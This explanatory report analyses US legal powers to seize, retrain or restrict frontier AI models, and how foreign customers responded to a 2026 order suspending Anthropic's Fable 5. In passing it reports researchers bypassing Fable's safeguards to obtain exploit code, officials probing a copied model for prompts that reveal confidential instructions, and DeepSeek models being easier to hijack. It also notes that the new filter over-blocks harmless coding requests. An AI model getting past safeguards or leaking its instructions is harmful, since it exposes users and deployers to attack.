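Presidents have tried to take over companies without a clear statute. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that the case, named after Youngstown Sheet & Tube, is the leading one on presidential power.

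Courts usually judge presidential power by the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who sent agents to collect a developer's weights without authority from Congress would be in the uncertain category at best. Congress let the general requisition power expire, and a court could read that as opposition, though letting a power lapse is weaker evidence than voting it down.

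The Court also noted in 1952 that two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it hadn't met. One was Title II of the DPA, which expired the next year. The other, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. If a company refuses the order, the president can take over its plant and run it, and must pay fair compensation.

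The 1948 law is probably the most direct route to a developer's data centre, and seizing the building would include the weights stored there. But the government must first order an "article" from the developer, and a digital file may not count as one. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about digital models of teeth sent over the internet, that the word covers only physical things in a trade law. A court might read the 1948 law the same way. Seizing the building also wouldn't give the government the staff who know how to run it.

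### What the government would owe

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) extended this protection to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data in order to sell its pesticides, and objected when the agency used the data to assess competitors' products.

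The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data. The law guaranteed companies confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so using data submitted in those years without Monsanto's consent could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency might use companies' data. Monsanto still submitted data in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim over the uses the law had set out. The Court also declined to block the programme, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

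The terms on which developers hand over weights may therefore matter more to them than the secrecy of the weights. If a company gives weights to government testers and an intelligence agency then starts running the model, the company has a good claim if it received a written promise of confidentiality, but almost none if it signed terms that allow any government use.

Congress might one day require developers to deposit their weights before releasing a model. The government would compare this to pesticide registration. Developers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government owed farmers payment for raisins they had to surrender under a price-support scheme. The government couldn't treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit given in exchange for the crop. Part of the dispute would therefore be whether permission to release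 a frontier model is such a benefit. The pesticide comparison looks stronger for a model that can break into company networks, because both products can be dangerous.

Courts normally award what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. That is hard to work out for frontier weights, because nobody sells them outright. Suppose that a licence for government use is worth $100 million a year, the most Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could have paid. Suppose also that the model is worth $10 billion to its developer and that the government's copy has a 4 percent yearly risk of theft. The expected loss for a year is

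$0.1 billion + (0.04 × $10 billion) = $0.5 billion

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the expected loss from theft could exceed the value of the licence. A court might not award compensation for a theft that hadn't happened, in which case the developer would have to show that investors would pay less for a company whose main secret someone else also held. Such a claim can take years, and by then the model would be obsolete.

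A government that already has a copy and keeps using it after the contract ends is in a stronger legal position. If the government infringes a patent or a copyright, the owner can sue for money but can't get a court order to stop the use. It's unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, because training produces them automatically, but either way the developer is more likely to be compensated than to get its model back.

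Compensation for the whole company would be on another scale. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all DPA spending in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service, which would have bought

$30.4 billion ÷ $380 billion = 8%

of it. The Pentagon has used Title III, the part of the Act that funds industry, to buy shares. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of stock in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials. But Lawfare notes that the Act makes no mention of buying equity, and nothing in Title III makes an owner sell.

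### Free speech claims

Forced retraining would raise a First Amendment question no court has settled. If a developer's training choices are expression, an order to remove Claude's reluctance to help with mass surveillance would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

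The free-speech claim seems weaker against a demand for a copy of the weights. A developer that hands over a file isn't made to say anything new and can keep training its models as it likes. Some courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but people don't use weights that way. If officials issued the order to punish public criticism, the developer would do better to argue retaliation, the ground on which Anthropic won in California.

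### Why a threat can be enough

Hegseth didn't need a court to agree with him if the threat itself changed Anthropic's mind. As Rozenshtein noted, legal uncertainty can help the side making the threat. The Act's reputation adds to the threat's force. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker's 2021 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that merely mentioning the Act makes some people think of nationalised industry.

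A developer can give in even when it expects to win. Suppose it sees a 70 percent chance of victory in court, which would still cost it $200 million in legal fees and nervous customers. Defeat would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of resisting is then

(0.7 × $0.2 billion) + (0.3 × $2 billion) = $0.74 billion

so if giving in costs $500 million, it gives in.

A demand for weights would put the developer under more pressure than a demand for service. Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic would obey a formal order under protest and ask a court for an emergency block, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A company that wins in court can stop providing a service, but it can't take back weights that officials have already copied. A developer ordered to hand over weights would therefore have to go to court before complying and, if the court was slow, risk criminal penalties by refusing.

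Amodei refused despite the threat, and the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the Act. One reason it didn't invoke the Act may be that the Pentagon didn't want a fight with a supplier it depended on. An official told Axios before the meeting, "We need them and we need them now." Outsiders can't tell whether the threat made other developers more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, since some had already agreed to them for unclassified work.

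Officials can also use their legal powers to bargain for things the law does not entitle them to. In August 2025, the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. No export law entitled the government to that money. An administration could similarly offer a developer permission to sell a model abroad in exchange for a copy of the weights, and neither side would have much reason to challenge the deal in court.

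### What Congress could settle

H.R. 7688 would limit when the president can issue Title I orders, but it wouldn't decide whether weights count as materials that the president can allocate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would allow these orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president who wanted a copy of a model for everyday defence work would then have to declare an emergency first. Presidents do this often. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, bar share purchases under the Act that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company, and set up a subcommittee to study technologies including AI.

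Congress could settle the question with a short statute that either allows or forbids orders to hand over weights. If it allowed them, it would also have to decide whether they override a developer's usage limits, which agencies may use the copy, and when they must delete it. Developers would care most about having a judge review an order before the transfer, because a later ruling can't undo the transfer.

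Rozenshtein wants Congress to set rules for military AI instead. He thinks that if Congress had already passed laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen. Such rules would remove one motive for demanding weights, but a government might still want a copy in case its supplier went bankrupt or cut off its access.

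A clear statute would largely answer the objections based on *Youngstown* and the major questions doctrine, which concern whether Congress has authorized the government's action. The government would still have to pay for the weights, and a developer ordered to retrain its model could still claim that the order violated its freedom of speech.

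## How do foreign customers react when a provider's home government can reach its models?

As the US government has tightened its control over American AI developers, foreign customers have complained loudly and their governments have put public money into alternatives, but most customers seem to have kept buying. A bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Nairobi that relies on an American model can't sue the US government as the developer can, or vote it out as Americans can. Foreign customers' fears have little to do with who holds the weights, because the US government can do most of what worries them through its legal power over the developer.

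### Three separate fears

Customers may fear that the provider's home government will read what they send to a model, cut them off from it, or alter it.

| Fear | What the government needs | Would a copy of the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| It reads customers' data | An order to the developer or its cloud firm, or a way into their systems | Hardly, because the copy contains no record of customers' conversations |
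| It cuts off service | An order to the developer | No |
| It alters the model | Influence over what the developer releases, through law, pressure or ownership | Not to make the change, but it helps officials find weaknesses |

Retraining or deleting a government copy does not affect the servers customers use. The copy is useful mainly for research. An agency could try millions of prompts on it without the developer noticing, find one that makes the model reveal confidential instructions, and use that prompt against a foreign ministry that relies on the model.

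### How American law reaches data abroad

American law can reach data that American providers store in Europe. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin, and the company refused to hand them over. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which makes American providers produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read messages. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said it had never happened.

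Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers the messages of foreigners abroad, has looser limits. A special court reviews the general rules each year, but no judge approves individual targets, who numbered nearly 292,000 in 2024 by the government's count. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a renewal in March 2026 lets officials compel providers' help until March 2027, and that Congress is considering whether to extend the law.

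Both laws can reach only what a provider has. A storage company can let customers encrypt their files and keep the keys, but a model normally has to read a prompt to answer it. Developers also have reasons to keep prompts. Anthropic stores the data of customers who use Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits this policy has "real costs" for its relations with customers.

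### Schrems II and its successors

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it about as well as Europe does. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, has twice persuaded the EU's Court of Justice to strike down agreements that treated American protection as good enough. In the second case, Schrems II, the court ruled in July 2020 that American surveillance went further than necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it.

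After Schrems II, companies could still send data abroad under standard contracts if they checked that surveillance wouldn't undermine the protections those contracts promised. European regulators suggested encryption as an extra protection, but they couldn't think of a technical measure that would work if the foreign provider had to read the data, as most AI services must. Confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's operator, might eventually solve this problem.

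A third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, is still in force. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that it survived its first court challenge in September 2025 and that the challenger, French politician Philippe Latombe, appealed the next month. In 2026 the US Supreme Court gave critics another argument by ruling that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework, need not be independent of the president. Schrems's organisation, noyb, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026) reported in July that Schrems was planning a new lawsuit.

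American and European officials who oversee the framework said in November that the ruling didn't threaten it (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). A European company can therefore still use the framework to send customers' details to an American developer that has joined it. The company would be unwise to count on this for long, given what happened to the first two agreements.

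### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards and went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic, then found a way to get past Fable's filters and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

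At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models. The rule applied to foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

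According to Anthropic, Fable had already reached hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built it into their work had to stop mid-task, and those that used it through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. On June 23, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. In its later tests, even its small model Haiku 4.5 reproduced the one exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, and outsiders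 could check several of them.

The government may also have worried about theft. In an article carried by Insurance Journal, Bloomberg reported growing concern in Washington that insiders might help adversaries steal weights. Only the part of the directive covering Anthropic's foreign employees could have done much to prevent this, since ordinary users have no access to the weights.

On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, trained while the company worked closely with the government, that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. So customers everywhere got back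 a slightly different product because of an American order. This is a mild case of the third fear, and officials didn't need a copy of the weights to bring it about.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used these powers to control access to a running model before.

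The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. The letter also treated use of the model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software over the internet wasn't an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

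Rozenshtein explains that the law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself. But weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would hardly affect foreign customers. The government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument, that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to releasing the model. It finds this argument weak because, under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't treated as an export, even though an expert could work out the source code from it.

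The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may never rule on whether they were legal. The legal doubts give foreign customers little comfort anyway, because Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey and a successful lawsuit would have taken much longer.

### Washington chooses the customers

The government continued to influence releases after the controls ended. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing their names with officials. It released the model more widely in July with the administration's approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this practice is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic.

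The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get early access to their cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration's unpublished review framework, which followed in August, covers only closed models (those whose weights aren't public), and that it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner.

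Even close allies couldn't rely on early access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Leading developers had previously let the institute test models before release, but Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. By mid-October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

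### What customers did next

After the June shutdown, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Christakis replied in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But when access to Mythos 5 began to return in late June, American organisations got it first.

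Governments responded mostly by spending money, though many of the programmes had already begun. Britain had launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April. In June the European Commission proposed laws to expand Europe's own cloud and AI industry, and British defence firms including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

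Procurement rules had already begun to change, mainly because of worries about cloud services. France's strictest security label for cloud firms limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million cloud tender that scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law.

Some public bodies have left American suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved its officials' email off Microsoft's software in 2025. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs after the US sanctioned its prosecutor and he reportedly lost access to his email. Microsoft denied cutting off the court. These cases show that some buyers will accept the trouble of moving, but they involve office software. There is little public evidence that the June directive has caused large AI contracts to move.

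Surveys suggest a stronger shift toward local providers than market data do. In 2025, the research firm Gartner found that 61 percent of the western European technology chiefs it surveyed expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local cloud providers. European firms' share of their home cloud market was about 15 percent that year, roughly the same as in 2022.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper way to avoid depending on a foreign provider. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers than the United States. Some surely are, but Chinese models also appeal because they are cheap. In a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor,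 nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, though few of them had much reason to fear an order against foreigners.

European officials mostly responded by asking for more access. Within days of the models' return, the European Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In late June, while Fable was still unavailable, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supplies for the AI industry.

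### What independence would cost

In *Sovereign by necessity*, published in August, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey make the fullest argument for reducing this dependence. They argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the June directive showed a foreign government could withdraw it within days. A country could then lose its best defensive tools while attackers continued to use open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts.

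Most states cannot realistically respond by building a frontier model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a frontier developer must keep reinvesting to stay competitive. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper forms of independence.

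| What a state could buy | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control of data and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
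| Testers and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what it buys |

These are orders of magnitude, but a simple calculation suggests that the first row is plausible. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each and 100 gigabytes per chip, it needs

5.6 terabytes ÷ 0.1 terabytes = 56 chips

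plus room for working data, and Moonshot recommends at least 64. The cluster's price works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so equipment for one running copy costs about $2 million to $3 million. Serving a whole government would take many copies, as well as staff and electricity.

An open-weight fallback would be weaker than the closed model it replaced. In tests that British and American officials published in July, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to store an open-weight model on their own machines and practise switching to it. They also want governments to negotiate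 guarantees of notice and continued access. The White House gave American national security agencies much the same advice in a June memorandum.

Foreign customers compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why allies duplicate things they could buy. But a navigation satellite works for more than a decade, while a frontier model falls behind within a year or two, so keeping an AI equivalent of Galileo up to date would mean rebuilding it repeatedly.

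Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works, so the June directive may not be an aberration even though it lasted less than three weeks. September's request to keep new models from British testers supports their argument, though its reversal within weeks suggests that allies have some influence.

### The forecasts after Snowden

People made similar predictions in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how the NSA collected data from American internet companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. It assumed they would lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market to competitors. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, thought the whole American technology industry could lose as much as $180 billion.

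Some customers did leave. Germany's government ended a contract with the phone company Verizon, and Brazil bought Swedish fighter jets instead of Boeing's, reportedly in part because of the spying. But Amazon's cloud revenue went from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016:

12.2 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 3.9 times as much

European providers didn't benefit much either. Their share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022.

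The predicted shift to foreign competitors didn't happen on a scale visible in the market, though American firms' sales might have grown even faster without the disclosures. American services were better or cheaper, and moving a company's databases is slow and risky.

The comparison may be too reassuring for AI developers. A customer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and repeating some tests, which is much easier than moving a database. Surveillance also does most customers no noticeable harm, whereas everyone who used Fable noticed when it stopped. On the other hand, customers in 2013 had no free alternative comparable to Amazon's cloud, while those who stay with American models today do so even though they can download Chinese ones.

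### The same fear about China

Western governments apply a similar test to Chinese models. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government systems soon afterwards. Officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work.

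| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Reading customers' data | CLOUD Act and Section 702 | National Intelligence Law and other security laws |
| Cutting off service | Export controls, used in June 2026 | Export controls, with no well-known use against a released model |
| Shaping the model | Pressure during release reviews | Rules since 2023 that require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" |
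| Outside checks | Independent courts, Congress and the press | Courts and media under Communist Party control |

Both governments have the legal power to compel their companies in secret. There is more public evidence of the American government using its powers than of the Chinese government doing so, including Snowden's documents and the June directive. This is partly because American companies sue, courts publish some of their rulings, and employees talk to reporters. The lack of similar evidence from China is a poor guide to how often officials there issue orders.

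The clearest evidence against Chinese models is censorship, which anyone can see by asking DeepSeek about the Tiananmen Square massacre. There is less evidence of sabotage. The security firm CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. The firm thought this could be an accidental side effect of training. American officials also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American ones, but that could reflect weaker safety work rather than sabotage.

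The Chinese government's access to a customer's data depends on how the customer uses a Chinese model. Prompts typed into DeepSeek's app go to servers in China. If a hospital in Denmark downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines with no outside connection, the Chinese government can't read the prompts or switch off the model, though the hospital still has to worry about what the developer trained into the model. In July, the Little Tech Association, a group of American start-ups, asked the US government to distinguish between these two uses when it regulates Chinese models.

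A foreign government that wanted to be safe from a cutoff would need its own copy of a model's weights, for the same reasons the Pentagon does. American developers rarely offer foreign customers the weights of their best models. Chinese companies offer the weights of their own models for free, though Beijing could stop them from releasing the next version.

### What lost trust would cost

Losing foreign customers would leave American developers with less money for research and security. Suppose half of a developer's revenue comes from abroad and one foreign customer in ten leaves. It loses

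0.5 × 0.10 = 5%

of its revenue. If its sales were doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about a month. A developer whose growth had stalled would feel it much more.

The loss of influence could matter more than the money. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American models has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. That gives Washington some leverage, but using it encourages the country to find a substitute. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that countries worried about losing access would probably turn to Chinese AI. An ally that did so could have weaker cyber defences or a model with hidden faults, which could also put American forces at risk because they share networks and secrets with their allies.

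Restricting allies' access can also harm American security directly. If Britain's institute gets a model weeks late, the developer also learns weeks late about any flaw the institute finds.

So far, though, foreign buyers have mostly complained but kept using American suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. The head of government affairs at Cohere, a Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where possible and to "build around what we can't."

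Whether the American government holds a copy of the weights would make little difference to these customers' fears. Government ownership of the developer would give them more to fear, because officials could then read data, withdraw a model or change it without having to compel anyone. If the developer stays private, Washington could address the fear of a cutoff by publishing its criteria for restricting a model, consulting allies beforehand and exempting their cyber defenders, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their service, but such a promise would have helped Fable's users only if a judge could have acted within 90 minutes.
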